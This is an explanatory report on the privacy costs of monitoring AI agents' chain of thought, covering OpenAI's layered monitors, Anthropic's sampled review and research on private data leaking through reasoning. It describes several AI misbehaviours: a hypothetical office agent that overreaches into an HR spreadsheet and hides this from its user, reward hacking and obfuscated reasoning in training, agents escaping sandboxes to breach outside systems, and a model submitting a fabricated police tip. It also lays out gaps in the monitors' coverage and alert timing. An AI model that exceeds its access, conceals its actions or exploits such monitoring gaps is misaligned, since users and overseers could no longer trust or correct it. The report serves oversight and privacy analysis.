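# Privacy and governance costs of monitoring AI agents' reasoning

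## What is monitored, and how monitoring differs from authorisation and containment

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line or a company's mail system. Many agents run on reasoning models, which write out intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. Since 2025, AI developers have used this text as evidence of what their agents are doing. Another model reads the chain of thought and the record of the agent's actions, and raises an alarm if something looks wrong. Reading the chain of thought also reveals a good deal about the person who gave the agent its task.

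### An office agent books an appointment

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a worker has an office agent with access to her mail, her calendar and her company's files. She asks it to book a time next week for the follow-up appointment her doctor wants.

| Step | What the agent writes in its chain of thought | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which doctor? There should be a letter. | Searches her mail for "referral" and opens a letter from a neurology clinic |
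| 2 | They want a scan to rule out multiple sclerosis. So it's the clinic, not her GP. Check her week. | Opens her calendar |
| 3 | Tuesday clashes with a meeting with HR about reduced hours, probably because of this. Thursday is free. | Picks Thursday at nine on the clinic's booking page |
| 4 | The form wants an insurance number. Not in her mail. The benefits folder has a spreadsheet for all staff. She didn't ask me to go in there, but it's the quickest way. | Opens the spreadsheet and copies her number |
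| 5 | Done. No need to mention the spreadsheet. | Submits the form and tells her the appointment is on Thursday at nine |

The worker wanted all of this except the spreadsheet, which lists every employee's insurance number. Nobody gave the agent permission to open it, and the agent did not mention it in its final message.

The record is the stored log of the agent's work. It holds the worker's request, the tool calls, the outputs and, if somebody keeps it, the raw reasoning, which is the chain of thought exactly as the model wrote it. Users often see only a summary of that reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models while they run, notes that OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5.5 reasoning models give callers only summaries, while Anthropic offers a mode that returns the raw text. If the office agent runs on one of those OpenAI models, the provider can read reasoning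 that neither the worker nor her employer sees.

A monitor is a model or program that reads the record and flags what looks wrong. Behavioural monitoring covers only what the agent does: tool calls, outputs and network traffic. In the office case, a behavioural monitor receives roughly the right-hand column of the table, which lists a mail search, a calendar lookup, an opened spreadsheet and a submitted form. It might flag the spreadsheet if somebody had listed the benefits folder as sensitive. Otherwise, opening it looks like a routine lookup, because the form required a number and the agent fetched it.

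Chain-of-thought monitoring covers both columns, so the monitor also receives the sentence in which the agent wrote that the worker had not asked it to open the folder, and the later one about not mentioning it. These are far better grounds for an alarm than a file name. But the monitor also receives the suspected diagnosis and the agent's guess that the illness explains the meeting about reduced hours. That guess may be wrong. It appears in none of the agent's actions, and if nobody kept the raw reasoning, there would be no record of it.

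Behavioural monitoring also exposes private information. A log that shows a booking at a neurology clinic already reveals something the worker might not want known, and the chain of thought adds the agent's interpretation of it.

### Three things that can happen to an action

When the agent tries to open the spreadsheet, monitoring observes the attempt and may raise an alarm. Unless something else stops it, the file opens, and a person finds out afterwards.

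Authorisation is a decision, enforced outside the agent, about whether it may take a particular action. Here the file server would check whether this agent has permission to open the benefits folder for this errand, and would refuse access. The decision does not depend on why the agent requested the file, so nobody has to read its reasoning.

Containment sets technical limits on what the agent can reach, whatever it tries. If the agent runs in an environment with no connection to the shared drive, any request for the spreadsheet will fail, and no one has to decide whether to allow it.

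In practice, monitoring and authorisation overlap. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, an account of the monitoring system OpenAI described in October 2026, reports that some critical alerts automatically pause the affected work. A monitor that can stop an agent resembles a permission check, but a permission check compares an action with a rule and can refuse anything the rules do not mention. A monitor estimates whether a stretch of text looks suspicious, and the action proceeds if the monitor misses something.

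Permission checks can fail when someone grants too much access. If the worker belongs to the HR department and the agent inherits her access, the file server will let the agent open the spreadsheet. A monitor could still catch this, since the agent wrote that the task did not require opening it.

Containment fails when the boundary has a gap, and it also restricts access that some tasks require. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training the company's most advanced models without live internet access, in sandboxes (closed environments that restrict what a program may do), on virtual machines, and behind network barriers that cut off the whole cluster of computers. An office agent working under those conditions could not make bookings, because it would have no internet access.

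OpenAI's earlier sandboxes also failed to contain its agents. In July 2026, agents escaped from one of its research environments and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone, and it now treats monitoring as one of several layers that compensate for each other's failures. This is a good argument for adding monitoring to containment, but not for replacing containment with it.

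### From a coding experiment to everyday use

Chain-of-thought monitoring owes much of its standing to an experiment OpenAI ran during one of its own training runs. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) describes how researchers monitored an unnamed model from the same family as OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, and stronger than both at hard reasoning. The model had to add features to software until a set of automatic tests passed. During training, it found that it could pass without doing the work, either by exiting the program before all the tests had run or by raising an error that made the testing framework skip them. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means collecting the reward through a flaw in how the developer measures success.

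The researchers then prompted GPT-4o, a weaker model, to look for cheating. They gave one version only tool calls and final outputs, and gave the other the agent's chain of thought as well. To score both versions, they searched the agent's code for the text strings that reveal the two tricks.

| | Behavioural monitor | Chain-of-thought monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Caught, early exit | 40% | 93% |
| Caught, skipped tests | 80% | 97% |
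| Caught, both together | 60% | 95% |
| Miss rate, both together | 40% | 5% |

Reading the reasoning cut the miss rate, the share of real violations that a monitor fails to flag, to an eighth of the behavioural monitor's. False alarms hardly rose. About 77% of the chain-of-thought monitor's flags matched one of the two tricks, compared with 81% for the behavioural monitor. This comparison is rough because correctly flagging some other form of cheating would count as a false alarm.

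This is an impressive result on a narrow test. The researchers could measure it only because both tricks were easy to find with a text search, and they concede that their monitor may have missed many others that they never learned about. The result also covers only coding, where a cheating agent's reasoning contains phrases about fudging the tests. An office agent that opens the wrong folder may write nothing so obvious.

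People call the method fragile because of the results in the second half of the paper. Baker and colleagues built the monitor's verdict into the training reward of a less advanced model, which penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. A little of this training made the agent more capable without making it cheat more. With further training, it learned to write harmless-looking reasoning and cheat anyway. The researchers therefore advise developers to avoid putting strong training pressure on the chain of thought, even if their models end up somewhat slower or weaker. They call this loss a "monitorability tax".

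Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell, from the available evidence, what an agent is doing. It differs from faithfulness, which is how accurately the written reasoning reflects what determined the model's answer or action. The office agent wrote that the spreadsheet was the quickest way, but the real cause may have been a quirk of training that the sentence does not capture. The account would then be unfaithful, yet the monitor could still detect that the agent was accessing the benefits folder.

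In July 2025 more than 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere published a position paper on chain-of-thought monitoring. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, judged the method promising but imperfect and fragile, and recommended using it alongside other safety methods. In their account, once a monitor flags a response, the developer might block it, substitute a safer action or examine the case in more depth.

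Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why monitoring a model's written reasoning might work. On hard tasks a model has to write out its reasoning, because the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, can carry out only so many steps in a row internally. A longer sequence has to pass through the written text, which serves as working memory. On easier tasks a model tends to write out its reasoning even though it could manage without doing so. They consider this tendency the weaker reason, because training or awareness of being watched could override it.

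Booking an appointment is easy enough that the agent could have opened that spreadsheet without writing anything about it. Most of what employers worry an office agent might do, such as open the wrong file or message the wrong person, also seems to need no written reasoning, so a monitor in an office depends largely on the agent's habit of writing out what it is doing. The position paper warns against a "false sense of safety" where a task does not require written reasoning.

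The paper also lists ways the opportunity could vanish. Heavier reinforcement learning (training by reward) might make the chain of thought less readable as English. Developers might train it directly to be short or inoffensive. New designs might let models reason in internal numerical states, with no text to read. *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, covers the same theme and adds commercial pressures to the technical ones.

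Developers began monitoring before these doubts were resolved. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system already monitoring the company's internal traffic, and by November 2026 OpenAI was monitoring its frontier models in most internal and external deployments. *Monitoring Monitorability*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, found current frontier models generally but not perfectly monitorable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up, but bases this on indirect measures that it describes as imperfect.

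### The objection from privacy

The warnings so far are that a monitor might miss something. Another objection, also from 2025, is that anyone who reads a model's reasoning also reads about its user's affairs.

The office case shows that monitoring an agent's reasoning raises a privacy concern beyond those of logging in general. The worker gave the agent access to her mail so that it could run an errand. To learn about her health from the underlying material, someone would have to go through her mail, calendar and HR meetings and piece the information together, but the agent has already done this in its reasoning, in a few lines of plain English.

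She had already given all this to the provider, because the model could not book the appointment without processing the letter, but keeping a record of the letter goes further than processing it. Some business customers rule out such records through zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider keeps no customer prompts or outputs once it has processed a request. A monitor that relies on stored records has little to review under such a contract.

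Another reply, which has some force, is that the reader is a machine. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI's monitoring of outside customers does not routinely pass flagged cases to the company's human reviewers. Where the product allows it, the system pauses the conversation and gives the user information to review, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. The provider's staff therefore do not routinely see the worker's private information, but her employer's security team might. Her employer may be the reader she would least want to see a sentence that connects a suspected illness with her request for shorter hours.

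Monitoring can also protect privacy. The agent opened a file containing every colleague's insurance number, and the alarm that exposes the worker's diagnosis protects those colleagues.

Developers also cannot easily solve this problem through training. They could reward agents for leaving private details out of their reasoning, but Baker and colleagues advise against this kind of direct pressure on the chain of thought. An agent that learns to leave out a diagnosis may learn to leave out other things. Their experiment does not measure how large this effect would be, because it penalised signs of cheating rather than personal information. Following their advice would help preserve the monitor's evidence, but it would also leave private details in the reasoning.

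How much privacy people should give up for the monitoring of an agent's reasoning depends on what that monitoring can reliably do, and developers are preparing to rely on it heavily. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company wants the first threshold to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. The position paper of July 2025 had left open how monitorable a chain of thought must be before anyone treats it as a "load-bearing" safety measure.

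## How an agent's reasoning is recorded, screened and passed to people

*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes how OpenAI used GPT-5.4 Thinking to monitor its own coding agents in early 2026. The monitor received the full history of each session: the instructions, the agent's replies, its chain of thought, its tool calls and whatever the tools returned. Within 30 minutes of the end of a session, it assigned a category and a severity level. It passed only suspicious cases to staff on OpenAI's safety and security teams.

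OpenAI's monitoring system reviewed tens of millions of sessions over five months. About 1,000 triggered an alert of moderate severity, or six or seven a day, and many of those came from staff who were deliberately provoking the agents. No real session reached the top level, which OpenAI reserves for cases such as coherent scheming, where an agent steadily pursues a hidden plan. On these figures, moderate alerts sent fewer than one session in 10,000 to a human reader.

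That is a small number of opened records for a system that read nearly every line. The implications for safety are less clear, because OpenAI conceded that it could not yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor missed in real traffic. The company did report that the monitor had flagged every session that employees had separately reported, but this is a fairly weak test because employees can report only what they notice.

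Reading the agents' reasoning had practical uses. In one session, Tarre writes, an agent met an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it before settling on an approach that followed the rules. OpenAI found that the wording of its instructions had encouraged this, and rewrote them. Similar incidents became rarer but did not stop.

OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic fell outside its monitor's coverage, but that figure does not apply to the other work agents do inside the company. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal cybersecurity evaluations. The company had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour in those evaluations, according to *OpenAI* (2026), an article from the Spanish-language technology news site Diario TI.

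### The four layers

OpenAI described its expanded system on 29 October 2026. It has four layers, each of which uses more computing power on fewer cases than the one before. NDTV Profit and Diario TI give the fullest accounts of how a session passes through the system.

**Layer 0: activation probes.** The first layer consists of small classifiers that look for patterns in the numbers a model computes internally while it works, rather than in its text, then either flag the activity or don't. OpenAI has set the probes to catch as much as possible, accepting false alarms as a result. The company is still assessing whether they can recognise kinds of misalignment that nobody has seen before, so it also sends the next layer a random 5% of the traffic they did not flag.

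That 5% also affects people whose agents behave well. If the office agent that booked the doctor's appointment ran under this system, and OpenAI drew its sample errand by errand, each clean errand would have a one-in-twenty chance of being passed to the next layer. After 14 errands, the odds would be about even that at least one had been passed on. The next layer is still a machine, but it receives the actual sentence about multiple sclerosis, whereas a probe produces only a score.

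OpenAI doesn't run the probes on traffic from frontier reinforcement learning, the training of its most advanced models, or from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent. This traffic goes straight to the next layer, where a model reads the reasoning whether or not it looks odd.

**Layer 1** is a reviewing model that receives the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use, with the same context the agent had when it acted. It checks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation, and flags cases that need a closer look. For frontier training and internal Codex use, it runs at the end of each turn (the work between one instruction and the next). It also runs each time an agent condenses its history into a summary because its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, is filling up. OpenAI is moving towards checking this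 traffic at least every 30 minutes.

In the office example, the reviewer would have to read the whole errand to find the two sentences about the spreadsheet.

The second layer is another agent, which investigates when the reviewer flags something. It has its own tools and can check what an evaluation was for, read the watched agent's history across all its context windows, reconstruct the order of events, and write and run code in an isolated environment to examine evidence. OpenAI runs two versions. Security investigators look for incidents that may need someone to step in, such as a sandbox escape. Alignment investigators look for behaviour worth further research, even when there is no immediate danger.

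A flag therefore leads people to read more of the worker's records. To judge whether the office agent broke a rule, an investigator needs to know what the worker asked for, what she had allowed on earlier errands, and whether the insurance number was available elsewhere, which means looking through her messages, mail and calendar. The alignment version also makes this search easier to justify, because "worth studying" is a looser reason to go through somebody's records than "may need stopping".

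**Layer 3: comparison with outside evidence.** The last layer covers only sensitive workloads, including internal Codex use, evaluations and training runs. It compares the conversation record with network logs, system telemetry (measurements that machines report automatically) and information from earlier incidents. The security investigator uses this comparison to decide whether to alert a person. Alignment reviewers look for recurring patterns in reports from many cases. If a workload skips this layer, the security investigator from Layer 2 can alert people directly.

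The network logs are valuable because they do not depend on what the agent chose to write. If the reasoning describes a mail search but the log records a connection to an unknown server, the mismatch is evidence, however harmless the reasoning sounds. Comparing cases helps detect coordination between agents. Chetan Arora, a specialist in software systems and cybersecurity at Monash University, told The Indian Express that current monitoring is particularly likely to miss such coordination, which is visible only at the level of the group (*When AI agents slip the leash*).

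None of this changes the training run that a flag comes from. OpenAI leaves the agent's reward unchanged and keeps the flagged sample in training, and the monitors work alongside the run without delaying it. The company wants to avoid teaching models to hide their cheating, as happened in Baker and colleagues' experiment. As a result, an agent that gets a reward by cheating during training keeps it, even after the monitor has caught the cheating.

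### Which traffic it covers, and when people hear of an alert

OpenAI monitors every reinforcement learning run, evaluation and tool-use environment for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, its flagship. It also monitors all internal Codex traffic and most workloads of the models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. It applies an adapted version of this monitoring to outside customers' tool use on models above the critical cybersecurity threshold in its safety policy. That version covers only some kinds of request, and Diario TI notes that customers' zero-data-retention terms may limit the context it can use.

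When paging is on, the most urgent security alerts usually reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes. Whether paging is on depends on the traffic.

| Traffic | Where screening starts | When alerts page OpenAI's staff |
|---|---|---|
| Training of frontier models | Reviewing model | At any hour |
| Internal evaluations | Activation probes | In working hours |
| Internal use of Codex | Reviewing model | Paging is off |
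| Outside customers, most capable models | Adapted version of the system | No routine escalation to staff |

OpenAI says it restricts paging hours because there are too many false alarms to page people around the clock for every alert. The Codex row is unusual because a model reads all of that traffic turn by turn, yet none of its alerts page anybody. Employees who use Codex therefore lose as much privacy as they would if the alerts did page someone, while the company gives up much of the speed that would justify the screening. OpenAI says it is working on a safeguard that would pause an agent's activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. This would help most when nobody is on duty.

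OpenAI ran the expanded system on the recorded behaviour of the agents that had attacked Hugging Face. In this replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, Business Today reports. Detection was much slower in the real attack. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI's employees found clues in internal logs only over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*.

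The replay is good evidence that monitors should be switched on, but weaker evidence that the new monitors would catch the next incident, because OpenAI already knew about the July attack while it was expanding the system. The company ran the test itself, and Diario TI points out that nobody has published an independent validation. A replay of one incident also doesn't show how many other alerts the security team would have had to handle that day.

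Outside frontier training, OpenAI's alerts page people only during working hours. The July incident began in an evaluation, and the breach of Hugging Face itself began on Saturday 11 July. Under the October rules, an alert at 7 p.m. on a Friday could wait 62 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday. That would use up the whole 30-hour margin, unless the alert was one of those that pause the work automatically.

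The second incident happened live, during a training run in September. A model exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. OpenAI then paused frontier reinforcement learning while it strengthened its containment. This is better evidence than the replay because nobody knew in advance what the monitors had to find. But frontier training is the only kind of traffic where an alert can wake somebody at any hour, so 18 minutes is probably close to the fastest the system can get an alert to a reviewer.

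### Why most alarms are false

OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. According to Diario TI, monitors running on the GPT-5.6 Sol model caught significantly more than those running on its sibling models, Terra and Luna, though OpenAI admits this was partly because it had tuned the monitoring prompt for Sol. OpenAI's October description gives no numerical detection rates. Much of the design deals with false alarms.

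Suppose agents carry out 10 million sessions and break a rule in 100 of them. The first-stage monitor detects 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent sessions. A second stage re-examines every flagged session and keeps 90% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones.

| Invented example | Real violations | Innocent sessions |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged by the first stage | 90 | about 10,000 |
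| Still flagged after the second stage | 81 | about 500 |

A false-alarm rate of one in a thousand sounds excellent, yet after the first stage fewer than 1% of the alarms are real. The share of alarms that are real is

violations × detection rate ÷ (violations × detection rate + innocent sessions × false-alarm rate)

and when innocent sessions outnumber violations by 100,000 to one, the last term swamps the others. For half the alarms to be real, the first stage could wrongly flag only about one innocent session in 110,000. This is also why success in a test says little about the workload in ordinary use. In OpenAI's coding experiment of 2025, most of the monitor's flags were right, but the agent in that training run had taken up cheating. The same monitor would produce a far lower share of correct flags among agents that seldom cheat.

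If a person needed ten minutes for each alarm, reading all the alarms from the first stage would take almost 1,700 hours. The second stage reduces the alarms to 581, which would take less than 100 hours to read, and about one in seven is real. However, it also raises the number of missed violations from 10 to 19. A third stage as good as the second would leave about 73 real alarms and 25 false ones, with 27 violations missed. Each extra stage therefore flags fewer innocent people but misses more violations.

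Real layers probably filter less well than this multiplication suggests. The multiplication is correct only if an innocent session wrongly flagged by the first stage is no more likely than other innocent sessions to be wrongly flagged by the second. If both stages are models from the same company reading the same text, both may well flag the same harmless but peculiar sentence. Layer 3 of OpenAI's system is less prone to this problem because it uses network logs, which are a different kind of evidence.

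In the same example, the random 5% sample of sessions that the first stage passed as clean would contain about 500,000 innocent sessions and, on average, 0.5 of the 10 missed violations. About 60% of the time, it would contain no violations. The sample is therefore a poor way to catch what the probes miss. It makes more sense as a way to estimate how many violations they miss, since each one found represents about twenty among all the sessions passed as clean. Even then, OpenAI would need a great deal of traffic, or more common violations, to learn much.

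For privacy, what matters most is how many alarms reach a person, because each false one opens the record of somebody whose agent did nothing wrong. In the example, that happens 500 times. Suppose one of those alarms involves a colleague of the office worker, and the colleague's agent had full permission when it opened the benefits folder. The reviewer needs a few minutes to confirm this, and by then has also read whatever the agent wrote about the colleague's health, marriage or search for another job.

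The 81 true alarms also expose innocent people, because the agent broke the rules in those sessions and the user may have asked for nothing improper. The office worker, for example, never asked for the spreadsheet. Google DeepMind's experience suggests that her situation would be common. Diario TI (2026) reports that the company's prototype monitor reviewed about a million tasks by coding agents, and that its June 2026 plan for controlling AI agents attributed most of the flagged events to misunderstandings or excessive zeal on the agent's part. It is therefore fairer to count all 581 opened records as intrusions on users' privacy, and to weigh them against whatever harm the 81 correct alarms prevent.

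The company can also change how many records people open. If it makes the monitor more sensitive, as it might want to after an incident, people will open more innocent records.

### Anthropic's review after the fact

Anthropic described a slower arrangement in its August 2026 risk report, which covers data up to 15 July. An automated system reviewed transcripts of internal use after the work had finished, using monitors that were weaker models than the ones they watched. A separate monitor searched training data for reward hacking, and Anthropic says it does not train its models against that monitor. Diario TI adds that human review ran days behind and that Anthropic said the monitors covered most high-risk internal use but gave no percentage.

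For part of the traffic, the system reviewed only 0.2% of transcripts. In the worst incidents, from April onwards, Anthropic's models gained access to the real systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests that were left connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner. All of these incidents fell within the traffic sampled at 0.2%, according to a reading of the risk report on the blog ai.rud.is (2026). The tests also ran without the safeguards against misuse that Anthropic puts on its released models.

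A company can learn what its agents usually do from a random sample of one in 500 runs, but such a sample is nearly useless for finding something that happened only a handful of times. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked one company's website in four separate runs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The sample would have a 0.8% chance of including at least one of those four. An agent would have to misbehave in about 350 runs for that chance to reach 50%.

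Anthropic found the incidents by rereading its stored records. It began the review on 23 July and says it stopped all cybersecurity evaluations the same day, after finding transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. The earliest incidents were about three months old when the review began. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the review included more than 141,000 evaluation runs. If all of them belonged to the sampled traffic, routine monitoring would have covered about 280.

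At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website and claimed to have information about an unsolved murder. It had invented the information. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms.

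Anthropic held the agent's record but took 72 days to discover the tip, on 28 September. It told the police on 7 October, and they called the delay unacceptable. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reports that the tip did little harm because the website treated it as spam and investigators never saw it. The spam filter stopped it at once, without access to the agent's reasoning.

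Comparing those 72 days directly with OpenAI's 15 minutes would be unfair, because an agent that leaves its sandbox crosses a line set in advance, while submitting a form looks like ordinary work and the instructions allowed it. More generally, Arora writes in The Indian Express that a monitor needs a boundary to check against, and that organisations often deploy agents without specifying one.

The absence of an alarm can also mean that no monitor was running. For almost a year, until April 2026, Anthropic's misuse classifiers did not run on traffic from the platforms where outside contractors rate its models. The gap covered about 133 million exchanges by roughly 50,000 people, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The lapse concerned possible misuse by people, not misbehaviour by agents, but it shows that screening and recording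 can fail together. The same fault disabled both the blocking and the logging of suspicious exchanges, so anyone looking for them later had to search the raw transcripts. In another incident, which ai.rud.is cites from the risk report, an employee's AI use was neither logged nor covered by the automated monitoring.

Since the summer, Anthropic has moved closer to OpenAI's approach. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from 31 August, describes a real-time classifier for its cybersecurity evaluations that can block an action, end the task and alert a person. The company built a similar classifier for its riskier training environments and modified it so that models would have no incentive to evade it. It also extended its after-the-fact review to most other internal use of agents running on its frontier models. Outside reviewers who tested or examined the two companies'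 monitoring during 2026 found coverage gaps at both.

Sampling may protect the people in the records less than it appears to, because the 499 transcripts in 500 that go unread stay in storage. The summer's incidents gave both companies a reason to go back to them. Anthropic's search eventually covered 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's headline. The cybersecurity tests among them would contain few private details, since Anthropic says they ran on separate infrastructure without access to customer data, but transcripts of ordinary work with an agent would contain many more.

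OpenAI has been doing the same, reportedly at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. The Indian Express describes the company searching vast quantities of data to find out how far its agents' unauthorised access went. Such a search often benefits outsiders who did not know that an agent had accessed their systems. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about possible unauthorised activity on their systems, and it could hardly have identified them all without records of what its agents did.

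## Personal and confidential information in written reasoning

An agent's stored reasoning usually reveals more about people than its final answers do. In the appointment example, the agent's reasoning included a suspected diagnosis, but its final message gave only a day and a time.

A model that needs a fact tends to write it out before using it, and this is how most private information enters its reasoning. Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *Leaky Thoughts*, examined 100 samples of reasoning that contained private data and classed about three quarters of the leaks as direct recollection of a single detail. For example, when a question concerns the user's age, the model writes down the age, even if it then declines to share it.

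Weighing what to disclose has the same effect. If the worker asked her agent to tell her manager that she would be out on Thursday morning, a considerate agent would leave out the reason, but it might well write "don't mention the MS scan" in its reasoning. The message would be discreet, but the record would contain the diagnosis and show that the agent considered it sensitive.

Agents also infer things, as the office agent did when it linked the worker's illness to her meeting about reduced hours. Once recorded, a wrong guess of this kind can do as much harm as a correct one.

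### Private in one setting, ordinary in another

Researchers who test models for privacy often rely on contextual integrity, a theory Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. Under this theory, whether information is private depends on the setting in which somebody shared it. Each setting has norms about who may pass what to whom, and passing information in a way that breaks them violates privacy. Green and colleagues give the example of a medication history, which a healthcare provider may need but a travel booking website does not need.

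The clinic wrote to the worker about her scan, and she let her agent read the letter so that it could book the appointment. If the booking page asks for the reason for the visit and the agent fills it in, the suspected diagnosis goes back to the clinic. If an alert about the spreadsheet sends the same sentence to her employer's security team, the diagnosis moves from a medical setting into an employment one, while HR is considering her hours. Her colleagues gave their insurance numbers to whoever runs the benefits scheme, so using those numbers for another employee's errand raises the same problem.

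The theory also weakens the defence that monitoring reveals nothing new because the provider had to process the letter anyway. Reading a letter to book a visit and searching it for signs of misconduct are different uses, even inside one company. The search isn't necessarily wrong. People may come to accept automated screening of their agents, as they accept spam filters that scan their mail, and the colleagues in the spreadsheet have good reason to want it. But a worker who has never heard of chain-of-thought monitoring can hardly have accepted it.

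### More careful answers, less private reasoning

Green and colleagues tested 13 openly available models, ranging from 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to more than 600 billion in DeepSeek's V3 and R1. Some were reasoning models and others were ordinary models from the same families.

One probing test gave a model an invented person's profile with 26 details, such as age, medication and religious beliefs. The model also received a task, such as booking a restaurant table, and a request for one of the details. The task determined whether sharing that detail was appropriate. Usefulness was the share of appropriate details that the model shared, and privacy was the share of cases in which it revealed nothing it should have withheld. Combining 20 profiles, 8 tasks and 26 details produced 4,160 cases. Another model, GPT-4o mini, searched both the answers and the reasoning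 for personal data.

The agentic test was closer to office work. Models operated simulated versions of a shopping site, Reddit and GitLab (a site where programmers share code), with up to ten actions per task, and the researchers checked whether those actions included private details. Reasoning models generally completed more tasks, but the effect on privacy varied. Alibaba's QwQ-32B kept private data out of its actions in 93% of tasks, compared with 88% for the ordinary Qwen model it is built on. In the probing test, it did worse than that model, scoring 87% to the other model's 95%.

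Another experiment varied only the length of a model's reasoning. Whenever one of three reasoning models was about to stop early, the researchers inserted a phrase such as "But, wait" to keep it going. Increasing the reasoning from 175 to 1,050 tokens (words or pieces of words) raised the privacy of the answers by 9.85 percentage points on average, but it also raised the share of reasoning texts with at least one private detail by 12.35 points. The usefulness of two of the models fell by 7.8 and 3.5 points as they began to omit details that the task required.

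Longer reasoning can make an agent seem more discreet in its messages while putting more private data in its reasoning records. An employer who reads only the messages would miss the added data.

Researchers instructed the models to use placeholders instead of real names, addresses and similar details in their reasoning, but this had almost no effect. Most models used a placeholder in about 1% of cases or fewer, and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest rate, at about 5%. Depending on the model, 19% to 78% of the reasoning texts contained at least one real detail.

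Green and colleagues tested 2025 models on questions about invented people and left out commercial models, many of which hide their raw reasoning, so the exact percentages may not apply to current agents. Current agents probably still write private details in their reasoning, though, because an agent that weighs whether to share a detail is likely to name it.

### Conclusions that nobody told the agent

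Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, describe an assistant that prepares a worker's weekly expense report. It finds a restaurant charge in her bank statement, a matching lunch in her calendar, a contact card that identifies her lunch companion as a competitor's recruiter, and a web search about non-compete clauses. No single item shows that she is looking for another job, but the assistant combines them and mentions the likely job search in the report, which goes to her manager.

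The researchers built 1,000 synthetic tasks around this problem. Each pairs a harmless request with a sensitive conclusion that the request doesn't require and that can be drawn only by combining two or more of the sources. The model reads descriptions of six tools, chooses which to use, receives stored results from those tools, and writes its answer.

The main measures are the share of answers that complete the task (the completion rate) and the share that state or clearly imply the sensitive conclusion (the leak rate). One model judged the answers and a second checked its verdicts. People reviewed a 30% sample and agreed with the automated judgments of completion and leaks 90.3% of the time.

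With reasoning off, six models completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and leaked the conclusion in 88.6%. The leak rate rose from 78.7% when the conclusion needed two sources to 93.4% when it needed five. This is a poor sign for office agents, which are sold mainly on their access to mail, calendar and files at once.

Qiao and colleagues were able to rerun four of the models with readable reasoning. Turning reasoning on cut the models' average leak rate in answers from 89.4% to 81.4%, with no loss in completed tasks. The reasoning contained the sensitive conclusion 82.4% of the time.

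| Model, with reasoning on | Leak rate in answers | Leak rate in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 82.9% | 81.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 82.7% | 89.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.3% | 90.4% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 80.8% | 67.7% |
| Average | 81.4% | 82.4% |

The two averages are close only because Gemini's low figure offsets the others. GLM's reasoning leaked 7 points more often than its answers, and DeepSeek's leaked 11 points more often.

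In 440 (11%) of the 4,000 pairs of reasoning and answer, the conclusion appeared only in the reasoning. This share is small because most of the answers disclosed the conclusion themselves. In the 743 cases where the answer withheld it, the reasoning stated it 59% of the time, so anyone reading the reasoning would usually have learned it. In another 402 pairs, the conclusion appeared only in the answer, so the reasoning doesn't always include what an agent discloses.

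The leak rates are a poor estimate of how often this happens in real offices, because the researchers designed every task so that the inference was possible. They also define "sensitive" broadly. In one of their examples, a support ticket, the protected conclusion is that a person has "packet addressing signals" in a network trace, which few people would mind a colleague knowing. The comparison between answers and reasoning is more reliable, since both come from the same tasks and judges.

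### Leaks, extraction and permitted reading

Private details in an agent's reasoning can reach other people when the agent leaks them into its answer, an outsider extracts them, or an authorized monitor or reviewer reads the reasoning.

Some leaks happen because the model fails to separate its reasoning from its answer. Green and colleagues found reasoning in an average of 5.55% of answers from the reasoning models they tested, and in 26.4% of the worst model's answers. In one case DeepSeek-R1 declined to give a restaurant the user's age, started reasoning again inside its answer, and wrote that the user was 41.

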